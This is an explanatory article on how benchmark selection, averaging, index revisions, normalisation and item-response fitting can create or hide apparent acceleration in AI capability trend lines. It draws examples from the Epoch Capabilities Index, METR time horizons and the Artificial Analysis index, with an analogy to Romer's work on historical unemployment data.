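# Smoothing and aggregation artifacts in measuring AI capability trends

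## How benchmark scores become a trend line

A smoothing or aggregation artifact is a feature of a chart or estimate that comes from how people selected, merged or smoothed the data, rather than from what they set out to measure. Economists and educational testers have dealt with such artifacts for decades. They now also matter in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), because people can mistake a bend in a line of test results for evidence that progress is speeding up or slowing down. Hardly anyone plots the raw results. Turning them into a published trend line involves at least half a dozen decisions, and any of them can add or remove a bend.

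AI capability trend lines are built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many AI models and mark in the same way. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Once the best models get nearly everything right, scores flatten near the maximum and no longer show further progress, which researchers call saturation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Any trend line that covers a longer period therefore has to join several benchmarks together, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring trends.

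A frontier model is one that ranks at or near the top of existing models when it is released. The trend in a series of scores is its underlying direction and speed, ignoring brief ups and downs. On a chart, it appears as the slope of a fitted line, in points per year. Acceleration is an increase in that speed, measured on a scale the analyst has stated. A line that climbs at a constant 15 points a year shows no acceleration, however steep it looks.

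An average can rise even when no individual score does. Suppose four pupils score 50, 60, 70 and 80, for an average of 65. The pupil who scored 50 leaves, the other three get the same marks the next year, and the average is now 70. The five-point increase is an artifact of the change in who sat the test.

### The two main yardsticks

Most of the argument about AI acceleration relies on two measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, uses models tested on more than one benchmark to work out the benchmarks' relative difficulty, and a model earns a higher ECI by doing well on the harder ones. The scale is a convention that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150.

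METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the time horizon to measure AI ability in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which it expects a given model to succeed half the time. For GPT-5, that length is about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

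This figure measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on roughly a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest, so it does not have an even chance on each task of about two hours. METR also warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which is a problem because the newest models are the ones people most want to place on the line.

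A high rank on either measure doesn't guarantee that a model will do well at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two ranked highest on the ECI, met the institute's standard for an employee.

### From test results to a published claim

The current debate centres on a claim Epoch AI made in its analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, published on 23 December 2025. Epoch AI documented its procedure in enough detail for a reader to follow the data from start to finish.

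A trend line depends first on which models and tests are included. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, normally leaves out models from before 2023 and models with fewer than four benchmark scores. For this analysis, Epoch AI relaxed both rules to reach back to December 2021, which gave it 149 models, and it reports that dropping the early ones would not change its conclusions substantially. The mix of developers also affects the trend. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company's best models separately and observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the 2024 bend in the ECI came from OpenAI's results, while Anthropic's line bent only in late 2025. Some models are missing only because staff time was limited. As of its May 2026 update, METR had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 for this reason.

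The choice of tests can determine whether progress appears to accelerate. Epoch AI's April 2026 follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, examined four measures. Three of them, concentrated in programming and mathematics, showed acceleration. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. This benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Its result is weaker evidence against acceleration than it may seem, because it has only about a year of results from before the arrival of reasoning models (models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering), so a change in slope could easily have gone undetected.

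Next, the analyst combines the scores, either by plain averaging or with a statistical model such as the one behind the ECI. A single number per model is convenient, but it hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, with 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher on software, at 167. An index with more software tests could rank Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra.

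A model's combined score, and so its point on the chart, can also change after its release because the set of models and scores around it changes. In the data behind the December 2025 analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.03. In a later Epoch AI table, which includes models up to August 2026, GPT-5.2 is ahead with 153.31 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.06. These differences are well within the margins of error, so neither ranking deserves much trust.

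The choice of scale also affects whether a trend appears to accelerate. Suppose the best time horizon in four successive years is 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. If the vertical axis shows hours, the trend accelerates, because the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the same values form a straight line, with no acceleration. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of time horizons, so when it finds acceleration in them, the doubling time is getting shorter.

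Analysts who study the frontier usually keep only the models that beat every earlier score. In Epoch AI's December analysis, this reduced 149 models to 17. The filter can exclude strong models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026 with an ECI of 161.06, is left out because the company's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.71 in April. In its 2026 follow-up, Epoch AI also tried keeping the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.

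Some analysts also smooth the series, for instance with a moving average, which replaces each value with the mean of its neighbours. In December, Epoch AI fitted a line directly to the 17 points without smoothing them. In the follow-up, it filled in the days between releases, in one version by carrying the last record forward and in another by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. It used the straight-line version because more frequent model releases crowd the points together, which can look like faster progress.

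The last step is to fit a curve and test whether its slope changes. A line with a bend can always match the data at least as closely as a straight one, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding when a closer match justifies the added complexity. The analyst also has to choose the curve's shape. The follow-up compared eight shapes, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best on the three accelerating measures. In its later ECI table, Epoch AI puts those two slopes at 14 and 6 points a year, respectively.

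Fitting eight curves to four measures, each prepared in four ways, gives 128 fits. Epoch AI found that its main conclusions held across all four ways of preparing the data, which supports them. But all four start from the same index values, so comparing them cannot reveal a fault in the index.

### Steady trends and random walks

Whether a bend deserves attention depends on what the series would do if nothing had changed, and two different kinds of series can produce a rising line. Either could start at 100 and gain 2 points per step on average, with a random shock at every step. In a steady trend with temporary noise, each shock affects only the reading at that step. In a random walk with drift, each value equals the previous value plus 2 (the drift) plus a new shock, so every shock carries over into all later values.

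If a shock of +3 occurs at the first step and no others follow, the steady trend runs 105, 104, 106, 108, 110 and is back on its line by the second step. The random walk runs 105, 107, 109, 111, 113 and stays 3 points above that line permanently.

The random walk can cause a bigger problem when there is a shock at every step. Both series below have the same average gain of 2 and receive the same five shocks.

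| Step | Shock | Steady trend with temporary noise | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | −1 | 103 | 102 |
| 3 | +1 | 107 | 105 |
| 4 | +1 | 109 | 108 |
| 5 | +1 | 111 | 111 |

The random walk climbs 1 point a step for two steps and then 3 points a step for three. On a chart, its speed appears to triple, although the drift was 2 points a step throughout. The steady trend jumps 4 points at the third step and then returns to gains of 2. Both series have reached 111, but their forecasts differ. The expected next value is 112 for the steady trend, which returns to its line, and 113 for the random walk, which continues from its current value. If a coin toss decided the sign of each shock, this exact sequence would come up once in 32 tries on average, and many other sequences would also produce bends.

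It is not obvious whether temporary noise or a random walk better describes AI progress, and frontier scores probably contain some of both. A lucky run on a test is temporary noise. A better training method can have a lasting effect because later models can build on it, much as each shock in a random walk carries forward into all later values. To the extent that scores behave like a random walk, the trend will bend at times even if the average rate of progress hasn't changed, and a statistical test that assumes temporary noise will flag too many of those bends as real.

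### The dispute over 2024

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and it cites a similar speed-up in METR's time horizons later that year as consistent with this. The researcher Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that a shared measurement artifact could explain both. He suggested that, at about the time reasoning models arrived, both measures came to rely on tests that separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply, which would make steady progress look faster. If so, the agreement between the two measures is not independent evidence of a speed-up, because the same kind of change in tests would have produced it in both. Lewis presents this as an explanation that fits the data and does not claim to rule out a real speed-up.

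Forecasts made by extending such trend lines depend heavily on the slope. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, works through a case its author considers unlikely, in which a time horizon of 87 hours doubles every month. After seven months, it reaches 11,136 hours, or about 5.3 years of forty-hour weeks. If it instead doubled every seven months, the pace of the original time horizon trend, it would reach 174 hours in the same period, or a little over four working weeks.

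Developers also use measured changes in speed in safety assessments. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial digest, Anthropic began using the ECI method in its safety-policy evaluations with Claude Mythos Preview. In its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic supports its judgement of the model's research abilities partly by reporting that, on internal measures, AI has not lastingly doubled the speed at which the company develops new systems.

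About six weeks later, METR published an outside assessment, which AP (2026) summarized as finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Both statements can be true, since a company can speed up for reasons other than help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that much of the confidential material its assessors saw had several plausible interpretations.

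Capability measures may soon matter even more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to set limits based on pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training) and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. An error in the measure could then change when a company is allowed to train its next model.

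## Averaging benchmarks that saturate and are replaced

The simplest way to turn many benchmark scores into one trend line is to average them. The problem is that each benchmark's score follows an S-shaped curve as models' ability increases, rather than a straight line. When models are far too weak for a test, they score near zero, and improvements in ability barely change the score. As their ability nears the test's difficulty, scores climb quickly until they saturate.

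The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and exp is the exponential function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One unit higher it scores 73%, and three units higher it scores 95%. At a score of p, the curve's slope is p(1 − p) per unit of capability, which is 25 percentage points at a score of 50% but less than 5 at 95%.

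### Three S-curves in one average

Suppose capability starts at 1 in year 1 and rises by one unit a year, so there is no acceleration. An analyst averages three benchmarks with difficulties of 0, 2 and 7.

| Year | D = 0 | D = 2 | D = 7 | Average (%) | Gain on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 33.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 0.7 | 46.2 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 73.1 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 10.5 |
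| 4 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 4.7 | 63.7 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 95.3 | 11.9 | 68.8 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 26.9 | 74.9 | 6.1 |
| 7 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 50.0 | 83.1 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.1 | 90.9 | 7.9 |

With scores written as fractions, the average rises by about 0.13 a year when C is 1, by 0.05 when C is 4.5 and by 0.09 when C is 7. Progress seems to slow by more than half and then speed up by 70%, but neither happened. The average rises quickly at C = 1 because two of the three benchmarks are on the steep part of their curves. It rises slowly at C = 4.5 because the easier two are nearly saturated and the score on the hard one has barely begun to rise.

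For any weighted average of such curves, the speed is

r × [w₁p₁(1 − p₁) + w₂p₂(1 − p₂) + …]

where r is the yearly growth in capability, each w is a benchmark's weight and each p is the current score on it. Only r measures progress. Everything in the brackets depends on which tests are in the average and how far along they are.

The brackets can also hide a real change. If capability growth doubled to two units a year at C = 4.5, the average would rise by 0.10 a year, compared with 0.13 a year at C = 1, so the doubling would look like a slowdown.

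The average speeds up and slows down because the benchmarks are unevenly spaced in difficulty, not because of the S-shape alone. In a long series of benchmarks with difficulties two units apart, scores on a new test start to climb just as scores on an old one flatten, and the average's rate of increase varies by less than half a percent. When the difficulties are five units apart, the average rises almost twice as fast at some points as at others. To know which case applies, an analyst needs estimates of the difficulties, which an index like the ECI supplies and a plain average doesn't.

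### Replacing a saturated test

An index's basket is the set of benchmarks that enter its average at a given time. Index maintainers rarely leave a saturated test in the basket. Replacing it changes the index even if no model's answers change, as with the pupils' average. The following example has three models, released a year apart, and four tests, including S, a harder replacement for P.

| Test | Model X (year 1) | Model Y (year 2) | Model Z (year 3) |
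|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| Q | 60 | 66 | 72 |
| R | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| S | 12 | 30 | 48 |

Model X averages 62 on benchmarks P, Q and R, and model Y averages 67. Replacing P with S lowers X's average by 28 points to 34 and Y's by 23 points to 44, which doubles Y's lead from 5 points to 10. If the replacement happens between the releases of Y and Z, an analyst who records each model's average at launch gets 62 for X, 67 for Y and 54 for Z. Capability then appears to have declined, even though Z scores 10 points higher than Y on the new set.

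There are several ways to repair the series, and they disagree about the trend.

| Treatment | X | Y | Z | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 62 | 67 | 54 | +5, −13 |
| Old basket for all models | 62 | 67 | 71 | +5, +4 |
| New basket for all models | 34 | 44 | 54 | +10, +10 |
| Splice at Y, by difference | 62 | 67 | 77 | +5, +10 |
| Splice at Y, by ratio | 62 | 67 | 82.2 | +5, +15.2 |

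A fixed basket gives the cleanest comparison because every model takes the same tests, but the choice of basket still affects the trend. The old basket shows a slight slowdown because scores on P are near the maximum, while the new one shows steady progress. The new basket also requires someone to run test S on old models, which their developers may have withdrawn. If the replacement test is hard enough, the old models all score near zero on it, which flattens the early part of the line.

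Overlap splicing avoids the rerun by using a model with a score on both baskets to join the two series. Model Y has 67 on the old basket and 44 on the new, so the analyst either adds 23 points to every later score or multiplies it by 67/44. This removes the fall, but scores on the two baskets still rise at different rates. The gain therefore doubles or triples at the date of the swap, even though neither basket shows an acceleration there when it is held fixed.

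A second overlap model would have exposed the problem. Joining the series at X requires adding 28 points, while joining it at Y requires adding 23. Those shifts differ too much for any single shift to put the two baskets on one scale.

Chain-linking repeats the splice at every revision. Statistical agencies build many price indices this way because what shoppers buy keeps changing. For AI, the method is attractive because it keeps the tests hard enough to be informative. Its drawback is chain drift, in which a chained index moves away from the result of directly comparing its first and last points.

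Reweighting alone can make a chained index rise between two models with identical results. Suppose models 1 and 3 both score 40 on test A and 60 on test B, while model 2 scores 60 on A and 40 on B. The index's first version gives test A three-quarters of the weight, so model 1 gets 45 and model 2 gets 55. The second version gives test B three-quarters of the weight, so model 2 gets 45 and model 3 gets 55. Each version shows a gain of 10. Chaining adds these gains to produce the series 45, 55, 65, which places model 3 at 20 points above model 1.

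Noise in the links also adds up. If a lucky run inflates the overlap model's score on one basket, the error enters the link and stays in every later value, like a shock in a random walk. Averaging the link over many overlap models reduces the error.

### Weights and normalisation

The choice of weights affects the trend even if the weights never change. In the three-benchmark example, the equally weighted average rose by 13 points a year at C = 1 and 9 at C = 7. If the hardest benchmark gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each, the average rises by 8 points a year at C = 1 and 15 at C = 7, so the same steady progress appears to nearly double in pace.

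Normalisation, which means rescaling each benchmark before averaging, changes the weights in a less visible way. One common version uses the range of observed scores:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

One way to normalise scores is to give the best model on each test 100 and the worst 0. When the models so far range from C = 0 to C = 4.5, the best model scores only 7.6% on the hardest of the three benchmarks and the worst scores 0.1%, so normalising multiplies that test's influence about thirteenfold. The normalised average rises by 23 points a year at C = 1 and by 35 at C = 4.5, while growth in the raw average, calculated from the same answers, slows from 13 points a year to 5.

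A better model also shifts the observed range, which changes the index's past values. Once capability reaches 7, the top score on the hardest test is 50%, and the model at C = 4.5 drops from 100 to 15 on that test's normalised scale.

Dividing by a human baseline avoids that revision, since the baseline doesn't change when new models appear, but it still changes the weights. If people score 90% on one test and 30% on another, an extra percentage point on the second counts three times as much. Some analysts also cap the result at the human level, which replaces the S-curve's gentle bend with a sharp corner. If people score 50% on the benchmark with difficulty 2, that benchmark adds about 17 points a year to the three-test average just before models match them, and nothing just afterwards.

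Subtracting one constant from a single benchmark's scores and dividing by another does not change the slope ratio (the slope after a given date divided by the slope before it), as long as there is no cap. Averaging benchmarks that have different multipliers causes the distortion. Logarithms and other nonlinear transformations can bend even a single series.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

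The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes a weighted average of this kind, which developers and corporate buyers follow closely. The version history on the company's methodology page begins in January 2024 and lists nine versions for 2026 alone, from v4.0 in January to v5.0.1 in November. Joining the nine 2026 versions into one series would take eight links. If each link carried an independent error of about one point, the typical error by the end would be close to three points.

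Version 4.0 had the most visible effect. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three benchmarks that AI developers often cite in their marketing. Top scores fell from 73 under the previous version to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked…*. A monthly plot of the top published score would show this change of version as a drop of almost a third in measured AI ability over the New Year.

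In June the same thing happened to a single model within a week. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's newly launched Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on 9 June and 60 on 16 June, under version 4.1 of its index. For that version, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench because it "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently", moved two other tests to harder editions and shifted the weights towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools.

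The June revision also included a human baseline for GDPval-AA, a test of office work that uses Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. The company reset the scale so that human experts score 1,000, and it also changed the judges and the limit on steps. Claude Fable 5's rating went from 1,932 to 1,818. On the whole index, though, it led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 5 points before the revision and 5 points after it, so a revision can lower every score and still leave the gaps between models almost unchanged.

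A change in grading can shift scores even when the set of tests stays the same. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. That rise is small compared with the effect of swapping tests, but it is about half the size of some of the gaps that make news when a model launches.

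September's revisions did change the gaps. Artificial Analysis released versions 4.2 and 4.3 within days of the launch of GPT-6 Astra, so five leading models have scores from before and after both revisions. The older scores come from its report of 1 September and, for Astra, from its *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The newer ones come from its announcement of version 4.3.

| Model, at maximum effort | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
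|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |

Under version 4.1.1, GPT-6 Astra was level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 4 September, with version 4.2, Artificial Analysis put it 4 points ahead. By 9 September, with version 4.3, the lead was 6 points (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). OpenAI's measured improvement from one model to the next therefore ranged from 0 to 6 points, depending on which version was in use.

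The published weights explain part of this. Version 4.3 replaced the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the index. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on the old test and 52.0% on the new one, which accounts for about 4 of the 13 points it lost. Astra scored 59.1% on the new test and Sol scored 39.9%, which accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's 6-point lead. Version 4.2 had also cut the weight of GDPval-AA, where Astra's rating is about 45 points lower than Sol's, from 20% to 10%.

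Splicing the two versions together would not have fixed the series. If an analyst had only Astra's version 4.3 score and used any one of the other four models to link the versions, they would add between 12 and 14 points and estimate Astra's score on the old scale at 65 to 67. Its actual score on that scale was 61. Two of the four possible links would put Astra level with or ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 5 points higher than Astra on the old scale.

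There is some reason to prefer the newer basket. A test on which a leading model already gets 91% has little room to show improvement, so the old index may well have understated what Astra could do. But a swap can also favour one developer's strengths by chance, and five rounded scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The timing of revisions also makes trends harder to read. Artificial Analysis wrote in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through a run of major launches, then brought some forward because the frontier was moving so quickly. This is sensible for a buyer's guide, but it means the basket of benchmarks tends to change when models are improving fast. Analysts expect the trend to bend at such times, so they may mistake a kink caused by the revision for a real one.

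Version 5.0, at the end of October, removed three more benchmarks and replaced or upgraded several others. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, had widened from 3 points to 12. Open developers may have fallen somewhat further behind, but the example of X and Y shows that a gap can widen with no change in either model. Over two months, GPT-6 Astra's published score went from 61 to 53, and then to 57 with version 5.0.

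The company does take some precautions. When it revises the index, it reports current results under the new version, which is the fixed-basket repair with the newest basket. For AA-Briefcase, another office-work test with Elo ratings, it converts ratings from 500 to 2,500 into scores from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Ratings outside that range score 0 or 1. The range stays the same when a stronger model appears, though the company reserves the right to update it later. The company also freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model. Unlike a percentage score, a rating on this scale doesn't flatten as it nears the top, so gains count fully toward the index until the rating reaches 2,500.

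A new set of benchmarks can't easily provide a long history. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of its 110 entries, but only 15 had a version 5.0 total at the start of November. The gallery stores scores from different versions in separate fields, because a difference between versions can come from the tests as well as from the models. In June, Artificial Analysis described its Intelligence Index as a metric for tracking AI progress. With version 5.0, it launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time, on what it calls "one continuous scale".

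### Romer and the volatility of old unemployment figures

Economic historians met a similar problem in a century-long series of US unemployment figures. The official figures swung far more widely before 1930 than after 1948, and many economists took this as evidence that the postwar economy had become more stable. In 1986, Christina Romer's *Spurious Volatility in Historical Unemployment Data* argued that the change was an artifact of better data collection.

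Nobody had surveyed unemployment regularly in the earlier period, so researchers later reconstructed it from censuses taken years apart and filled in the years between with whatever annual figures existed. Those figures tended to cover goods that were easy to count, such as pig iron, coal and crude oil, whose output swings more than that of the whole economy. Romer later explained that researchers using this method were assuming the missing series moved one-for-one with these figures.

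Suppose 95 of every 100 people in the labour force have jobs, so unemployment is 5%, and a recession then cuts measured output by 6%. If employment is assumed to fall one-for-one with output, it drops to 89.3, and with the labour force still at 100, unemployment is 10.7%. But employers often keep staff on through a slump, and some people who lose their jobs stop looking for work, which takes them out of the labour force. If employment falls by only 3%, to 92.15, and the labour force shrinks to 99, unemployment is 6.9%. The reconstructed rise in unemployment is then 5.7 points, compared with a true rise of 1.9.

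Romer couldn't survey the workers of 1900, so she took the postwar years, for which good figures exist, and rebuilt their unemployment series using the cruder prewar methods. This gave her two versions of the same years, and any difference between them had to come from the method. The rebuilt series was consistently more volatile than the real postwar figures and nearly as volatile as the pre-1930 data, so most of the apparent decline in volatility disappeared once both periods were measured the same way.

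Romer (1986), in the companion paper *Is the Stabilization of the Postwar Economy a Figment of the Data?*, found the same kind of fault in the basket of an industrial production index. She compared 1866–1914 with 1947–82 and traced the excess volatility to early indices that overrepresented materials and intermediate goods. With consistent data, less than half of the apparent stabilisation remained. Such errors also matter outside economic history. Lecznar, Romero and Sarte (2012), in *Are Depression-Era Employment Swings Overstated?*, noted that the rapid fall in unemployment after the Great Depression seems to show that high unemployment need not persist, but cautioned that the swings may have been smaller than people generally believe.

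A weakness of this argument is that rebuilding both periods with one method assumes employment responds equally strongly to output in both. If the response changed between the periods, the rebuilt series would not show the change.

*Romer revisited* (2007) challenged her on this ground. It used unemployment records for individual American men to estimate the Okun coefficient, which measures how much the unemployment rate moves when output changes by 1%. The coefficient fell in size from −0.65 in the 1890s to −0.32 in the 1960s, so a 3% fall in output would have raised unemployment by about 2 points in the 1890s and about 1 point in the 1960s. This evidence suggests that a good part of the stabilisation was real. The two findings are partly compatible, since the old figures could have exaggerated swings that really were larger.

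Romer's test applies directly to AI indices. It would mean running the retired benchmarks on new models, rebuilding the old index and checking whether the bend is still there. Artificial Analysis makes this possible for IFBench, which it said it would keep running on new releases after removing it from the index. It has stopped reporting on MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, so its published results can't extend the version 3 basket to current models. The reply to Romer also applies, because a basket of exam questions from 2024 doesn't test long office projects or scientific programming and so would not show even a large acceleration in either.

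## Capability indices that place different benchmarks on one scale

Estimating each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability jointly, from the same scores, works better than plain averaging. Educational testers do this with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that lets them compare students who sat different exams. The ECI applies the same idea to AI. If its assumptions hold, it removes the false slowdowns and speed-ups that saturation causes in an average, but violations of those assumptions can also bend the trend.

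### The ECI formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the method on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, and, as before, C is the capability of model m and D is the difficulty of benchmark b. The new parameter, α_b, is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how steeply its score rises with capability. The higher α_b is, the narrower the range of capability over which the S-curve rises.

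Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a discrimination of 0.21, while WeirdML has 0.08.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

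A model whose index score rises from 140 to 150 gains 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other, but in the formula both gains correspond to the same 10-point improvement.

To get from a score p back to capability, an analyst turns the equation around:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

The logarithm in this formula is the log-odds of the score. The formula divides it by α, the benchmark's discrimination, so an error in α stretches or shrinks every gap the benchmark measures between models.

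### How overlapping results join the tests

Many pairs of AI models have no test in common. Suppose model A took only an easy test and scored 73%, while model C, released years later, took only a hard test and also scored 73%. Model B took both and scored 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, A's capability is 1 unit above the easy test's difficulty and B's is 3 units above it, so B leads A by 2 units. On the hard test, B's capability is 1 unit below the difficulty and C's is 1 unit above it, so C leads B by 2 units and A by 4.

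The actual fit does this for all models and benchmarks at once, choosing the values that bring predicted scores closest to observed ones. Its reliability depends on the overlap in which models took which tests. If a lucky run had given model B 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, its lead over A would have grown from 2 units to about 2.5. A two-point gain near 50% would have changed the lead by less than 0.1. When the models that connect two generations of tests score close to the maximum on the older ones, small errors can noticeably stretch or shrink one part of the trend line.

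### Zero, unit and regularisation

The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does halving them all while doubling every discrimination. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The published ECI instead sets the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points. That gap is 0.84 in the paper's units, so one of those units equals roughly 24 ECI points.

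These conventions affect the slope but not the ratio between slopes. The two anchor models came out about 13 months apart, so the pace between them is about 18 points a year by definition, however much capability actually improved.

Regularisation, by contrast, can change the slope ratio. It is a penalty on extreme estimates, which keeps a fit stable when data are thin. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for the earlier version of the index, which added this amount to the sum of squared prediction errors:

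0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (sum of all α² + sum of all D² + sum of all C²)

M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. With the 179 models and 38 benchmarks in the 2025 paper, the multiplier is about 0.0004. A discrimination of 3 would add as much to the total as mispredicting one score by 6 percentage points. That amount hardly matters for a benchmark with forty results, but it can matter for one with five, most of them near zero.

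In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every parameter. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. The new version has no fixed penalty, but it assumes that discriminations cluster around a typical value and estimates their spread from the data. It therefore still pulls the discrimination of a benchmark with few results towards those of the others.

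### The 2025 data and robustness tests

Ho and colleagues fit 253 free parameters to 1,324 scores. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks, or roughly seven benchmarks per model. Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself under consistent conditions and collected the rest from outside sources, whose methods varied.

To prepare the scores, Epoch AI rescales them so that random guessing counts as zero, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses the ECI to audit academic studies of AI. On a four-option test, 40% becomes 20%. If a model has results under several settings, such as different amounts of thinking, the index keeps the best result. This could slightly favour reasoning models, which often have more settings. If four settings were equally good and each result had a random error of about 2 percentage points, the best of the four would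 be about 2 points too high on average. Near the middle of the WeirdML and ARC-AGI curves, this equals between 0.4 and 1 ECI point.

The paper's appendix varies the main assumptions.

| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Admit models with fewer than four benchmark results | Similar capabilities, with more outliers |
| Anchor the scale to other benchmarks | Very small changes |
| Drop benchmarks at random, 100 times | Median speed of 0.54 units a year (95% range 0.43–0.64), against 0.55 in the main analysis |
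| Replace the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | Almost the same fit (R² of 0.868, against 0.864) |
| Compare benchmarks that developers report with ones they don't | Capabilities 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, not statistically significant |
| Add data from before 2023 | Speed of 0.42 units a year |

These results support the estimate of average speed, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the speed changed. A new anchor mostly shifts or stretches the whole scale. Random dropping removes old and new benchmarks alike, so any systematic difference between them would remain in nearly all of the 100 samples. The comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks used only tests created from 2024 onwards, so it couldn't detect such a difference either.

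With the early data added, the series shows a speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024, compared with 1.95 in the main analysis. Ho and colleagues consider the early results much less reliable because few models from before 2023 have scores.

### When the curve has the wrong shape

The formula assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same logistic shape once the analyst has shifted and stretched it. This assumed curve, called the link function, determines how much capability each extra percentage point represents. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark. The table shows the capability gains under three link functions. The asymmetric function, exp(−exp(−(C − D))), rises quickly from zero and approaches 100% slowly.

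| Link function | First gain | Second gain | Third gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Asymmetric curve | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The same answers show steady progress, a sharp slowdown or a mild acceleration. The straight line fitted the 2025 data about as well as the S-curve, so an analyst can't choose between the first two rows on fit alone.

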